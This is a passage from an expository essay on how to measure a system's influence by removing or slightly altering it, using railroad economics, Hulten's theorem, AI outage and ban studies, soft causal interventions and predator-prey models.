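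The lockdowns were also fat-handed, since they changed traffic, noise, pollution and the number of hikers at once. *Mammals responded to reduced road traffic* (2023), a commentary on the study, attributes the results to traffic. This fits the findings about roads, but for the ten-day journeys the effect of traffic is harder to separate from the other changes. Spring also differed between the years. Animals travelled further over ten days where the vegetation was greener in 2020 than in 2019, and Tucker and colleagues included this difference in their models to separate its effect from that of the lockdown. Most of the data came from Europe and North America, and the index of lockdown strictness covered whole countries, so it missed local rules.

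Species living in the same place responded differently to the lockdown. Mountain lions explored urban areas more, while black bears, bobcats and coyotes did not.

Tucker and colleagues compared the 73% increase with an earlier finding that the longest ten-day movements are 67% shorter in areas that people have altered heavily, and called the two effects similar in magnitude. They seem less similar than that, because reversing a 67% fall requires a tripling, whereas a 73% increase reverses a fall of only about 42%. The earlier figure also comes from comparing places, and the newer one from comparing years. The lockdowns are good evidence that the presence of people by itself affects animals' movements, but weak evidence of how much of the total effect it explains.

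### How many values humanity's influence has

"Humanity's influence on the Earth" has a numerical value only once we specify which outcome we mean and what we are removing, but that value is then often reasonably precise. Better measurements can reduce the uncertainty in the figure of 1.37 °C, but they can't determine whether to subtract the warming caused by early farmers, because that depends on which world we want to compare with ours.

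The values can also converge over time. Natural processes will remove the extra carbon dioxide over hundreds of thousands of years, so the temperature of an Earth that people left today would end up close to that of an Earth they never inhabited. The choice between these two worlds will always matter for mammals, though, because mammoths would be missing from the first and might be alive in the second.

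Some outcomes may have no definite value in a world where people never existed. For example, the species of tree that would stand on a particular hillside depends on thousands of years of accidents that no model can reconstruct, and a probability for each species would mostly reflect the modeller's assumptions. There is also no single figure for humanity's total influence. To add degrees of warming to lost mammals, somebody has to decide how much each matters, and Yudkowsky's measure similarly needs a ranking of outcomes.

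## A technology or a deployed AI removed from an economy

Market prices make wheat, steel and freight comparable, so an economist can state a technology's contribution in money or as a share of national output. This avoids having to weigh unlike effects, such as degrees of warming and lost mammals, against each other. But the economist still has to decide what would have replaced the technology, and in the best-known case the estimates range from under 2% to 25% of the American economy.

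### The United States without railroads

The economic historian Robert Fogel doubted the long-held view among historians that railroads were indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century. His early article *Railroads in American Economic Growth* grants that the railroads' victory over canals and rivers is "beyond dispute", and that shippers abandoned one waterway after another. But that victory shows only that rail was cheaper, not by how much. A shipper who pays $10 by rail and would have paid $10.50 by boat sends the whole load by rail and saves 50 cents.

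In a book of 1964, Fogel set out to measure the gap for a single year, 1890. He called it the social saving:

social saving = cost of moving the year's goods without railroads − actual cost of moving them

Fogel concentrated on farm products and divided their journey into two stages. The long stage ran from the big markets of the Midwest to the cities of the East and South. At quoted freight rates, boats would have been $38 million cheaper than railroads for this stage. Fogel then added the costs that the quoted rates left out. Boats lost more cargo, and using them required extra handling and extra wagon trips. Taxpayers had paid for many of the waterways. Merchants would also have had to keep larger stocks, because boats were slow and could not run when the water froze. With these costs included, the railroads saved $73 million, or 0.6% of gross national product (GNP).

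The short stage ran from the farm to the market, and without railroads crops would have gone by wagon to the nearest navigable water. According to an article in National Review, Fogel estimated that farming for sale would not have paid more than about 40 miles from a waterway, and that 76% of the farmland of 1890 lay within that distance. If farmers had still shipped every crop, the loss would have been $337 million, or 2.8% of GNP. Fogel also calculated the loss if remote farms closed, counting the income their land had earned, as $248 million, or 2.1%. Adding the loss from the long stage brings this second estimate to 2.7%.

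He then asked what people would have built instead, sketching about 5,000 miles of extra canals that engineers of the time could have dug and allowing for better country roads. These would have cut the loss on the short stage to 1.2% of GNP and the total to 1.8%. The 5% figure that also appears in accounts of his work, such as the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux*, is his upper limit for the railroads' whole contribution in 1890, not only for farm freight.

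The economist Paul David pointed out that the extra canals would have returned more than 50% a year. This could be a reason to include them, because somebody would surely have dug canals that profitable if there had been no trains. It could also be a sign that Fogel overrated them.

Fogel assumed that most long-distance shipments would stay the same without railroads, which overstates the loss. Suppose a railroad carries 100 tons at $1 a ton and a boat charges $3. The social saving is $200, the extra cost of sending all 100 tons by boat. But at $3 people might send only 40 tons. They would lose $2 on each of those tons and between nothing and $2 on each of the other 60. If the loss on those 60 averages about $1 a ton, the total is about $140. In a review of the method, the economic historian Tim Leunig compares social saving with consumer surplus, the measure that gives the $140.

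Fogel also held the rest of the economy fixed, which could bias his estimate downward. If railroads made factories larger or sped up invention, the social saving leaves out those effects. He examined one such link separately, disputing the claim that the American iron industry had needed the railroads' orders to grow before the Civil War, but he could not check every link.

### The same removal with different assumptions

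A county without a station still gains when the next county gets one, so comparing counties with and without railroads gives the wrong answer. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access:

market access = sum over other counties of (population ÷ freight cost^θ)

Donaldson and Hornbeck put the exponent θ, which determines how quickly trade falls as freight costs rise, at about 8. At that value, if freight raises the price of goods on arrival by 20% instead of 10%, a distant county adds only half as much to market access. They worked out the cheapest route between every pair of counties and estimated how farmland values had risen with market access between 1870 and 1890. Then they removed the railroads and worked out the routes again. They estimated that farmland would have lost 60% of its value, equivalent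 to an annual loss of 3.2% of GNP. The canals and better roads that Fogel proposed would have done little to reduce the loss, which suggests that he overrated them.

This is close to Fogel's 2.7%, even though the two methods have little in common. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, reached a much larger figure by dropping the assumption, shared by both methods, that resources produce the same value wherever they are used. Suppose a mill could turn another $100 of cotton, coal and labor into $120 of cloth, but a shortage of credit, for example, stops it from expanding. If higher freight rates make the mill buy $100 less of these inputs, those resources go elsewhere and produce $100 there. The country loses $20, on top of the extra freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found evidence in census records that manufacturers in many counties were in this position.

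According to a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, American productivity would have been an estimated 25% lower in 1890 without the railroads, a loss of about $3 billion. The railroads captured only 8% of the return to society on the money invested in them. Much of the 25% comes from a larger national population, because railroads let the country support more people. If those people had lived in Europe instead, the American economy would have been much smaller, but each person would not necessarily have been 25% poorer.

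| Estimate | What happens in the world without railroads | Loss in 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Boats and wagons carry farm goods, and remote farms close | 2.7% of GNP |
| Fogel, with adjustment | The same, with new canals and better roads | 1.8% of GNP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Trade takes new routes and farmland loses value | 3.2% of GNP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Factories that were already too small shrink, and the population falls | 25% of output |

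The first three rows concern agriculture, and the last adds manufacturing. The estimates differ more in which equations they assume still hold without railroads than in how the railroads disappear, though "no railroads in 1890" could also be called an ambiguous manipulation. The 25% estimate seems the best guide to how much smaller the American economy would have been. The lower estimates are better guides to how much farmers and their customers would have lost without trains if the rest of the country had stayed the same.

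### Whether there had to be railroads

The philosopher Jon Elster raised a more basic objection in *Logic and Society* (1978). To say what would have happened without railroads, we need a theory of how economies develop. The better that theory is, the more it explains, and it may well explain why railroads had to appear, which would rule out the world we are using it to describe. Fogel had speculated that without trains, inventors might have developed the motor car sooner. Elster argued that a theory strong enough to predict this might also predict the invention of the train.

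The operation do(Railroads = 0) replaces only the equation for railroads, so we can use a theory that implies railroads to work out what would have followed if something had prevented them. This requires the theory to have a separate equation for railroads. If a single principle, that investors build whatever transport pays best, explains both the railroads and the canals, we cannot delete it for one and keep it for the other.

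In *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* (2017), the economist Scott Swisher describes a world that lacks the technology to build railroads, but where transport companies can still build the next-best thing, canals. Only the list of options changes. This approach seems to suit railroads, since it is easy to imagine that steam engines never became light enough to pull a train. It would be harder to apply to electricity, because removing the knowledge behind it would also remove a good deal of physics.

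### Hulten's theorem

Fogel spent years on one industry in one year. Economists have a quicker method, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 for an economy without the kind of waste that Hornbeck and Rotemberg found:

% change in national output ≈ (industry's sales ÷ national output) × % change in industry's productivity

If electricity companies' sales equal 2% of national output and they become 10% less productive, national output falls by about 0.2%. We don't need to know who uses the electricity or what for, because customers' spending already reflects how much a little more or less of it is worth to them.

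The theorem applies to small changes. If we use it for a complete removal anyway, we find that a country without electricity would lose 2% of its output. To see what goes wrong, let E be the supply of electricity as a fraction of today's, and suppose that everything else stays the same. Here are two imaginary economies, each with an output of 1 when E = 1:

- Hard to replace: output = 1 ÷ (0.02/E + 0.98)
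- Easy to replace: output = (0.02 × √E + 0.98)²

Electricity's share of output is 2% in both, so Hulten's theorem cannot tell them apart.

| Cut in electricity | Loss by Hulten's rule | Loss if hard to replace | Loss if easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 15% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 4.0% |

The rule works well in the first row and badly in the last. When customers cannot easily do without electricity, its price rises as it gets scarce and they spend a growing share of their income on it, so each further cut costs more than the one before.

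Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to larger changes by accounting for this shift in shares. For example, the oil shocks of the 1970s cut the supply of oil by about 13%. Oil's share of world output was 1.8% before the shocks, so Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.13 × 1.8%, or about 0.23%. By 1979 the share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%, almost three times as much. *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017), a Marginal Revolution blog post about their work, notes that sharp rises in the price of oil came before almost all American recessions, more than the size of the oil industry would suggest.

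We can average the two shares only if we have observed both. Nobody has observed what people would pay for the last few units of electricity in a modern country, so the correction works for a 13% cut, but we lack the data to use it for much larger cuts, let alone a removal. Similarly, we may be able to use a company's spending on AI services to estimate roughly what it would lose if they got slightly worse. To estimate what it would lose without them, we need to know how easily it could manage some other way.

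### Italy without ChatGPT

Some evidence comes from cases where an AI service suddenly became unavailable. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned at the end of the month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one group's circumstances but not a similar group's. They measured the change in the work of Italian programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and subtracted the change among programmers in neighboring countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the approach of Easter.

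The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covered more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of software on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their total activity did not change, and nothing changed for users without an organization.

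A year later the same researchers replaced this version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days after the ban with four in the previous week. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing less experienced users down, or that it had been distracting them.

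The headline result for the same ban therefore went from a 50% fall to no overall effect, with a different sample and different main outcomes. Releases are rare, and the earlier estimate rests on a drop in the daily chance of one from about 2.4% to 1.2%, so the later study is safer to rely on. Both studies describe a very mild removal, because Claude, Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot still worked in Italy, and searches for ways around the block jumped within days. *Beyond Code* (2025) covers the same ban over a longer period, comparing Italian developers week by week with others in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The period after the ban is useful because any difference the ban caused should shrink once it ends.

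### Outages and trading

AI services also fail by accident. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 such failures at 30 providers since the start of 2025 and used it to study automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new trading program and when the program trades, so Wu could separate the failures' effect on writing software from their effect on running it.

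After an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new programs was 67% of its usual level on the day of the outage, 82% on the second day, 66% on the third, and 123% on the fourth. The average was about 85%, a loss of 15% over the four days, whereas a study of the first day alone would have found a loss of 33%. The 15% is uncertain, since one of Wu's two methods of calculating the margin of error gives a range that includes no loss. Meanwhile, programs that were already running made arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between exchanges, at 99% of their usual rate. One kind of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, fell sharply during outages, but it depends on price swings, and Wu leaves the cause unresolved.

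Human traders seem to react as well. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just published news. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that small private investors' trading fell by 5.6% in volume and 6.3% in number of trades, and the result held up in a separate check excluding outages shorter than half an hour. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3% to 5% a year more than others. Better funds might have adopted it sooner, so they used outages to check that AI was responsible.

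These results show that people use AI for this work, since an outage would otherwise make no difference. They are weaker evidence of how much the AI is worth. A drop in trades one afternoon may harm nobody, and investors may place the missing trades the next morning.

Outages may also not come entirely from outside the economy. Woodward's fourth condition requires that an intervention be unrelated to other causes of the outcome. In Wu's registry, too much demand explains 19% of the outages at AI developers for which the provider stated a cause, though most providers give none. If a service fails because market turmoil has sent everyone to it with questions, trading is already heavy, and comparing that hour with a quiet one will understate how much the outage reduced trading. Wu reduces this problem by comparing hours within the same day.

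### One model suspended

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a U.S. export control directive suspended access to it for everyone, though close substitutes stayed available. The suspension lasted 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares 297 programmers who used Fable 5 in those first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is an older Anthropic model that scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill. During the suspension, about three-quarters of the first group's code submissions named Opus 4.8.

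Hua measured the share of submissions that programmers merged (accepted into a project) within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the change could be chance. After the suspension ended, 27% of the group's submissions named the model, down from 82% before it. Hua also found that the share merged fell by 0.9 points across five occasions when programmers chose to move to a newer model, which could also be chance.

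Hua attributes this to programmers mostly giving AI tasks that the older model can already do. This is plausible, but the merge rate also had little room to rise, since programmers had merged about 93% of this group's submissions before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of these submissions, 95% of the merges were by the submission's own author. A merge therefore shows that the author thought the work was finished, not whether it took half as long or contained fewer mistakes. The suspension may also have changed how fast the service ran and how much each person could use it, so it did not isolate the effect of the model's skill.

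### Three worlds without AI

Suppose that a programmer finishes 20 tasks a week with their favorite model. The other figures here are also invented:

| World | Tasks a week | AI's apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The favorite model is gone, but the next best is available | 19 | 1 |
| Every AI service fails without warning for a week | 10 | 10 |
| Nobody ever developed such AI | 14 | 6 |

In the last world, the programmer has kept up skills that they let slip in the actual world, and colleagues still answer each other's questions. Someone who wants to know what AI has added to programming needs the 6. The week-long failure exaggerates AI's contribution because people had arranged their work around the service.

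Real outages usually last hours, and estimates based on them tend to understate the loss instead. People put off the task and catch up later, as Wu's traders partly did on the fourth day. They also keep some benefits of having used AI. The trading programs kept running, and Wu cites a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. The estimated loss would therefore probably grow as an outage lengthened from an hour to a few weeks, and might shrink again over years as people retrained.

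Studies of temporary outages also miss effects that take years to build up, such as new companies, new inventions and students who never learn to program unaided. They therefore understate what AI contributes if most of these effects are gains, and overstate it if most are losses.

Difference-in-differences introduces its own error when the two groups compete. If Italian programmers lose two contracts during a ban and French programmers win them, the estimated effect is a loss of four contracts, although the two countries together have lost none. Railroads raise the same problem, since some of the business that a new line brought to one county came from another. Removing AI from only a few people has a further drawback, because the people around them keep it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked knowledge workers to keep diaries through four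 days without language models. The workers' colleagues and clients still had the models, and presumably still expected work at the usual speed.

Nobody can observe a world that never had AI, so we have to estimate it with a model, as with railroads. A model that deletes AI from today's economy will overstate the loss if it ignores the other software that engineers would have written with the same time and money. It will understate the loss if, like Fogel's, it leaves out what the technology made possible elsewhere. We can't say in advance which error is larger. For railroads, including manufacturing and population raised the estimated loss about eightfold.

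Comparing a model with the next-best one measures only what that model adds while its rivals exist. This understates AI's contribution as a whole because the remaining services fill the gap, just as clearing the Earth one square mile at a time would understate what life does. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Gemini as well. A study of these outages would come closer to measuring the value of having any chatbot at all, but only for a single morning.

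Even for a single company, today's second-best model may be the wrong comparison. If the company had never existed, its engineers and investors would probably have gone to its rivals, whose models might then be better than they are now. In that case the comparison overstates the company's influence. But if the rivals learned from the company's models, their own models might be worse without it, and the comparison understates its influence. The programmers who lost Fable 5 switched mainly to another Anthropic model, so Hua's result is very little evidence of what they would have done without Anthropic.

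## Small changes in place of removal

Hulten's theorem gives a good estimate of the loss from a 10% cut in electricity but a bad one for a total cut. One response is to measure a system's influence by changing it slightly, instead of removing it, and working out what follows. Statisticians, computer scientists and ecologists have all developed ways to do this. A small change requires no description of the world without the system, and a state close to the changed one has often been observed. But it answers a narrower question than a removal does, and the two answers sometimes have opposite signs.

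### Changing a variable without cutting it off

After do(X = x), X no longer depends on its usual causes. A soft intervention alters how X responds to those causes but leaves the dependence in place. The philosophers Eberhardt and Scheines (2006), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, contrast it with a hard intervention, such as a trial in which a coin flip alone decides who gets a drug. In terms of probabilities:

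- A hard intervention replaces P(X | causes of X) with P(X | intervention).
- A soft intervention replaces P(X | causes of X) with P(X | causes of X, intervention).

Both kinds act directly only on X, and every other variable responds to its own causes as before. A soft intervention therefore doesn't have to meet Woodward's requirement that an intervention override all the other causes of X, but it must still meet his requirement that it affect the outcome only through X.

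Eberhardt and Scheines use the example of income and health. To assign incomes at random, researchers would have to pay some people enormous sums and leave others with too little to live on. They could instead add $10,000 a year to some people's incomes, which would still depend on education and family background. Some hard interventions may be impossible even in principle. The philosopher John Campbell argues that nobody can make a person's belief independent of their earlier beliefs and experiences, or at least that if someone did, it would be doubtful whether the result was still the same person.

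The drawback is that small changes leave hidden common causes in place. Among the people who received the extra money, those with higher incomes may still be healthier partly because they grew up in richer families. So a researcher has to compare people who got the money with people who did not, much as economists do with instrumental variables.

A soft intervention has the advantage of preserving the links that a researcher wants to find. If we set a variable by force, we learn what it affects but nothing about what normally affects it. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, a single experiment with soft interventions on several variables at once can reveal the whole causal structure. Hard interventions may take up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments for N variables, or five for 16 variables. The single experiment needs more data, though, because the statistical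 tests are more demanding. Bareinboim (2022) describes a calculus for soft interventions that generalizes Pearl's rules for working out the effects of do(X = x).

### Shifting everyone's exposure a little

A modified treatment policy is a rule that takes the exposure each person would have had anyway and changes it. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies*, motivate the idea with physical activity. It is hard to imagine any intervention that would make everybody exercise for exactly 30 minutes a day. It is easier to imagine one that adds ten minutes to whatever each person does already. If a is a person's exposure, δ is the size of the shift and u is the highest exposure possible for people with the same history, the rule is

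new exposure = a + δ, if a is no more than u − δ; otherwise a

Díaz and colleagues apply their approach to patients on ventilators. Doctors measure how well the lungs work by the ratio of the oxygen in the blood to the oxygen in the air the patient breathes. They ask how many more patients would survive for 14 days if this ratio were 50 units higher in everyone whose lungs were failing.

The rule weakens positivity, the assumption that everyone in the study had some chance of receiving each exposure being compared. Removals often violate this assumption. For example, to estimate what a firm would produce without electricity, we would need similar firms that have none. A shift requires only that, for each person whose exposure changes, there is a similar person with an exposure δ away. The rule leaves everyone else's exposure unchanged. The researcher also doesn't have to assume that the effect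 of exposure is linear.

The policy can apply to individuals or to a population. A doctor might add ten minutes to each patient's own exercise, whereas a public health campaign might shift the distribution of exercise times without adding ten minutes for anyone in particular. In the campaign version, each person's new exposure is drawn at random from the shifted distribution for people with their history. When a study follows people over time, this version needs a weaker assumption about hidden common causes, because it doesn't depend on what each individual would have done next.

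Both versions still require the exposure to have a clear meaning, and making the shift small doesn't give it one. If total cholesterol changes by 1 unit instead of 30, the possible results are closer together, but the effect per unit is just as ambiguous. Making the shift small doesn't fix fat-handed interventions either, since half a dose of a pill usually has about half the side effect.

Another assumption is that one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's outcome. This would fail for AI use in an office, where colleagues read each other's work. *The causal effects of modified treatment policies under network interference* (2024) extends the method to units that affect one another. This seems essential for entangled systems, but it requires researchers to know who affects whom.

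### Changing the odds of treatment

Some treatments are all or nothing, so nobody can have slightly more of them. The statistician Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes changing each person's odds of treatment instead. If π is a person's present chance of treatment and δ is the factor by which we multiply the odds, the new chance is

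q = δπ ÷ (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 1.5, a patient who had a 25% chance of treatment now has a 33% chance, since odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 2. A chance of 50% becomes 60%, and a chance of 1% becomes about 1.5%. Each person then receives the treatment with this new probability, q. Kennedy compares this to judges becoming slightly more lenient, and applies the method to the effect of incarceration on whether people marry.

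Incremental interventions do not require positivity. They leave a person's chance of treatment unchanged if it is zero or one, so researchers don't need data on cases that never occur. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, explain that this helps most when treatment happens repeatedly. A trial with ten rounds, each with or without treatment, has 1,024 possible sequences, and Kennedy calculates that researchers would need nearly 12,000 patients to be 99% sure of seeing them all. An incremental effect is a single curve showing the average outcome for each δ, however many rounds there are. Kennedy still assumes that the treatment has a clear meaning and that researchers have measured the common causes of treatment and outcome.

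The curve mostly describes people whose treatment could have gone either way. For a small change in the odds, a person's weight in the result is proportional to π × (1 − π), which is 0.25 for someone with an even chance of treatment and about 0.01 for someone with a 1% chance. Even as δ falls to zero, everyone who was certain to be treated stays treated. Suppose every firm in a country uses electricity. Then π is 1 for all of them, and changing δ has no effect. The estimated effect of electricity is zero, but only because there are no firms without it to compare. Kennedy calls such effects more descriptive than prescriptive, because they show how outcomes vary with the intensity of treatment but not who should get it.

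### Moving one group to another group's level

Sometimes a researcher would like to change a state, such as depression, but nobody knows which programme would change it. Moreno-Betancur, Moran and colleagues (2019) address this case in *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial*. They used an Australian study that had followed teenagers into their thirties, and asked why those who had harmed themselves as teenagers were more likely to be in financial hardship at about 35. They considered four mediators, which are steps on the route from a cause to its effect: depression or anxiety, weekly cannabis use, having no university degree and having no paid work, all at about age 24.

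The obvious calculation would set depression to "absent" for everyone. Moreno-Betancur and colleagues object, as Hernán and Taubman did about obesity, that the effect would depend on the method. No programme is likely to eliminate depression either, since people who never harmed themselves also suffer from it. They therefore imagine a programme that brings the frequency of one mediator down to its level among people with a similar background who had not harmed themselves. In their simulation, each person's mediators are a random draw with the probability

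P(this mediator, in the comparison group) × P(the other three, in the self-harm group)

Financial hardship was 7.2 percentage points more common among those who had harmed themselves. Raising their rate of university completion to that of the comparison group would reduce the gap by an estimated 0.9 points, more than any other single change. Shifting all four mediators together would still leave a gap of 5.6 points. Only 148 of the 1,786 participants had harmed themselves, and the margins of error for all these figures include zero.

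This gives an ill-defined intervention a definite effect only by assuming that the imaginary programme affects hardship solely by shifting the mediators, which nobody can check because the programme doesn't exist. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the programme breaks any link between the mediator it targets and the others. Moreno-Betancur and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and that psychotherapy might leave a different link between mental health and drug use than antidepressants would. This second assumption affects the results. Four separate programmes, one after another, appear to reduce the gap by 1.9 points, while shifting all four mediators jointly reduces it by only 1.6. The researchers seem right to present the estimates as a guide to which problems a future programme should target, and as weaker evidence than a trial of a real programme.

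### Letting everyone else respond

In these methods, the people around the change mostly go on behaving as they did, but in an economy they adapt. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) addresses this problem for the ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An automatic auction decides which ads appear on each results page. If Microsoft changes how it scores ads, advertisers see different numbers of clicks and different prices, and change their bids. An experiment that changes the scoring for a few users wouldn't show this response, because advertisers bid for all users at once.

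Their solution borrows from physics. They suppose that the scoring rule changes so slowly that the advertisers are always in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better with a different bid. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find out how much clicks and costs respond to each bid. Microsoft may not alter bids at random, because advertisers expect to pay according to what they bid. But the auction ranks ads by the bid times the estimated chance of a click, so altering the estimate at random gives the same information.
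2. Work out what a click is worth to each advertiser. At the best bid, the value of the extra clicks from bidding slightly more equals their extra cost. If 10 more clicks would cost $20 more, a click is worth $2.
3. Require each advertiser's bid to remain the best one after a slight change in the scoring rule. This gives one equation for each advertiser, linking the rule, their bid and everybody else's bids. The equations together show how much each bid moves.
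4. Add the effect of the new rule with the bids held fixed to the effects of the changes in the bids.

In a formula, for a small change in the rule,

change in revenue = (direct effect + sum over advertisers of (response of the bid × effect of the bid on revenue)) × change in the rule

Suppose a small change would cost Microsoft $1,000 a day if advertisers kept their bids the same. If clicks become more valuable and advertisers raise their bids, the higher bids might bring in another $1,500 a day, for a net gain of $500. Someone who assumed that bids stayed fixed would predict a loss instead of a gain.

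Bottou and colleagues argue that the most active advertisers have probably tried slightly different bids and settled on one that works, so the method can predict their reaction to a small change without assuming they have perfect information. The researchers have no such evidence about advertisers who rarely appear, or about those who might start bidding under a new rule. The equations can also stop having a definite solution, for example if some advertisers can no longer find any bid that pays. What those advertisers do next depends on factors outside the model. Bottou and colleagues proposed treating the reactions of search users in the same way, but had not yet done it. The method doesn't show what advertisers would do without the search engine.

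### A lake with fewer predators

A model of a lake shows how a small change and a removal can come apart. Two species of prey compete for food, and a manager stocks the lake with a predator that eats only the first. Let N1 and N2 be the densities of the two prey species, each as a fraction of the density it would reach alone, and let P be the density of predators. The numbers are invented. At equilibrium,

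N1 + 0.5 × N2 = 1 − P

1.2 × N1 + N2 = 1

Solving the equations gives N1 = 1.25 − 2.5P and N2 = 3P − 0.5. At P = 0.3, N1 is 0.5 and N2 is 0.4. If the manager stocks slightly more predators, N2 rises by 3 units for each unit of P. The predator never touches N2, but it eats N2's competitor. This slope is well defined, and the manager could measure it by changing the stock a little and waiting for the lake to settle.

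Extrapolating the slope to a lake without predators gives N2 = 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.5, which is impossible. N2 dies out once P falls below about 0.17. After that, N1 has no competitor, and its density is 1 − P.

| Predators (P) | N1 | N2 | N2 predicted from the slope at 0.3 | Total prey | Total predicted from the slopes at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.29 | 0.525 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
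| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

We could replace the impossible −0.5 with zero, which happens to be correct. But the slope for N1 also predicts 1.25 without predators, when the true figure is 1, and we could not tell from 1.25 alone that it was wrong.

The total amount of prey is even more misleading. Removing the predators raises it from 0.90 to 1. But near P = 0.3, fewer predators mean slightly less prey, because N2 loses more than N1 gains. Extrapolating from this would predict that removing the predators cuts the total to 0.75.

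### Perturbation experiments in ecology

Ecologists run experiments of both kinds, and in 1984 Bender, Case and Gilpin described how to use them to estimate the interactions between species. In a pulse experiment, the researcher changes a species' numbers once and watches the community recover. In a press experiment, the researcher maintains the change until the community settles into a new state. In our lake, a researcher could estimate the direct effects of competition, 0.5 and 1.2, from how fast the populations first change after a pulse. A press on the predator would give the slopes of −2.5 and 3, which also include the indirect effects.

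Bender and colleagues urged particular caution about press experiments that lump several species together or leave some out. In the lake, an ecologist who counted all the prey together would find that the predator increases its prey, and would not know that one species was gaining and the other losing. Total prey is a macro-variable, like total cholesterol. Bender and colleagues were even more critical of studies that estimate interactions from natural changes in numbers, without any experiment.

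In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis found that if we know the strength of each direct interaction only to within a factor of ten, the long-term results of a press are highly indeterminate. We often can't say whether a species will increase or decrease, or which interactions matter most. If we knew only that the 0.5 in our first equation lay between 0.06 and 0.6, the slope for N2 could be anything from about 1.3 to 4.3. With two prey species the slope is at least always positive, but in a larger community a predator may harm a species by eating it and help it by eating its competitors, and we can't tell from rough measurements which effect is larger.

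Yodzis also warned against inferring long-term effects from short experiments. On the day after a cut in predators, N2 would hardly have changed, and an ecologist who stopped measuring then would report no effect. Even in a stable community, populations can also move further from their eventual sizes before approaching them. A slope should therefore be reported with the waiting time, as should the effect of a removal.

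In the 1960s, Robert Paine cleared the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State, kept them out, and left a neighbouring stretch alone. The starfish had been eating mussels, which compete with other species for space on the rock. Barnacles spread first, but mussels then crowded them out, and over time the number of species on the cleared stretch fell from 15 to 8. Like the predator in our lake, the starfish therefore affected many species that they didn't eat. Clearing only a few percent of the starfish might have changed nothing that Paine could count. However, he removed them only from that stretch, and the rest of the coast still supplied the young of species that would have been scarcer if every starfish had gone.

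### Influence as response to alteration

Lewis's later theory of causation, which he illustrated with the sergeant and the major, also relies on altering events. He defines an event C as influencing an event E if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from what happened, would have led to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. Lewis compares this to exploring a complicated machine by wiggling one part after another and seeing what else wiggles.

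The approach works best when a system has a backup, as the major had in the sergeant. Similarly, a company may greatly influence how people write software even if a rival would have supplied a similar tool.

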